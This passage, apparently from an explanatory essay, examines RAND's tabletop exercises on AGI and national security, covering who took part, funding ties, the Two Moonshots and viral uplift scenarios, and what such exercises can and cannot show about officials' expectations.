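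The players wanted to shut down infected machines but doubted that the government could. They didn't know which infrastructure to disconnect first, so they fell back on the Department of Homeland Security's list of critical sectors. They indicated that the United States "had not done the thinking" required for a response plan.

The players included former deputy secretaries and serving officials from several departments, so a widely shared government plan for such an attack probably didn't exist in spring 2025. A secret plan is harder to rule out, because anyone who knew of one couldn't have described it in front of think tank analysts.

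Most of the players were analysts. Current or former government officials filled 17 of the 50 places across the four exercises, and only the fourth exercise consisted entirely of officials. RAND first invited people from offices that worked on AI, then people from agencies that AGI might affect. It also invited people whom other invitees recommended and policymakers who had shown an interest in AI. The players were therefore partly a snowball sample, with some of the same biases as a podcast's guest list.

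RAND also has ties to some of the witnesses. Matheny runs it, and Jeff Alstott, who founded its Center for Technology and Security Policy, previously worked at the NSC and OSTP, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*. Open Philanthropy and the investor Jaan Tallinn helped pay for the exercises. RAND says donors have no influence over its findings.

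The exercises can't show whether the players expected AGI, because the researchers told them to imagine a crisis 12 to 18 months away. Girven, who works on the series, says its goal is "not prediction but preparedness".

The exercises are more useful for testing how officials would respond if they expected AGI. In the Two Moonshots scenario, which Predd and colleagues ran six times, an American company says it has built AGI and asks for government support. The players had to decide whether to believe the company, and their advice depended on what they meant by AGI and how much time they thought they had. Those who expected the first country with AGI to gain a lasting advantage favored an aggressive response that would bypass normal procedures. Players who worried more about safety were willing to give up some of America's lead for an understanding with China. Because people given the same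 scenario disagreed about what to do, the exercises weaken the argument that a government that expected AGI would obviously have nationalized or banned the work.

Even an exercise built around AI can produce advice that has little to do with AI. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes a scenario in which someone accidentally releases a virus designed with AI, causing a pandemic. Across ten exercises, the 119 participants, who included senior officials, gave the highest priority to better biological surveillance, which would also help against natural viruses.

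Governments can leave a public record by openly taking part in exercises on AI, so that outsiders don't have to rely on a former official's memory to know that the exercises happened. Canada's Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister, co-hosted a full-day exercise on AI and national security in spring 2025, according to CIGI's *AI National Security Scenarios*. Taking part didn't commit anyone to a forecast, however. Organizers could learn more about what officials believe by asking each player how likely they think AGI is before describing the scenario, and keeping the answers to compare with what the same people remember later.
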